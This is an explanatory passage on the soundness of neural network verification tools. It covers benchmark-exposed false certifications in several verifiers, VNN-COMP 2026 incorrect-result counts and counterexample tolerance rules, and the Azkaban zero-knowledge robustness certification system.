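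The benchmark exposed faults in three verifiers. When splitting neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT falsely certified all ten such input sets on two networks with average pooling, which replaces each window with its mean. Both use the auto_LiRPA library, which treated the stride as always equal to the window's width. The developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou falsely certified 29 of 30 input sets on one tanh network and two vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it uses Gurobi, but the cause remains unknown.

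Two verifiers that agree may share a bug. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false results on the benchmark networks they supported, but passing the benchmark does not prove that a verifier is sound.

VNN-COMP now includes a version of SoundnessBench. It also has a benchmark built from 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, using a construction similar to the one in the NP-hardness proof, so the correct answers for that benchmark are also known.

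In 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck or PyRAT. These counts include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs, but they don't capture all unsound reasoning. For example, SobolBox reports properties as proved after sampling and optimisation, which its developer acknowledges is unsound. It did this 204 times in the regular track, but the organisers recorded only two incorrect results for it.

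### Counterexample rules in 2026

Even a counterexample can be doubtful when the margin is close to zero. Earlier competitions accepted points that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample just outside the input set.

In 2026, the submitted input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output also violated the property exactly, the counterexample was correct and any tool that claimed a proof lost points. If the output only came within 0.0001 of violating the property, the tool that submitted the input still received full points, but tools that claimed a proof lost none.

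Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points when the margin is tiny. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so using one fixed version of it makes borderline decisions reproducible but does not establish what the network would do in exact arithmetic. They hope to eventually require proofs from tools that claim a property holds.

### Certifying a secret network

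A company may want to prove that its network is robust without revealing the weights. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation gave a stated result without disclosing its private inputs. These proofs usually work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so they have to represent weights and bounds with a fixed number of digits, which causes larger rounding errors than ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

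Das, Ng and colleagues found in *Azkaban* (September 2026) that earlier zero-knowledge protocols for certifying networks did not account for this source of unsoundness. Their system performs interval analysis with sound rounding throughout, including for inner products and division. It supports fully connected and convolutional networks, and they believe it is the first to certify robustness in zero knowledge. For a related fairness property, it produced proofs up to a hundred times faster than the previous best system. Because it relies on interval analysis, it is likely to work best on networks trained to have tight interval bounds.
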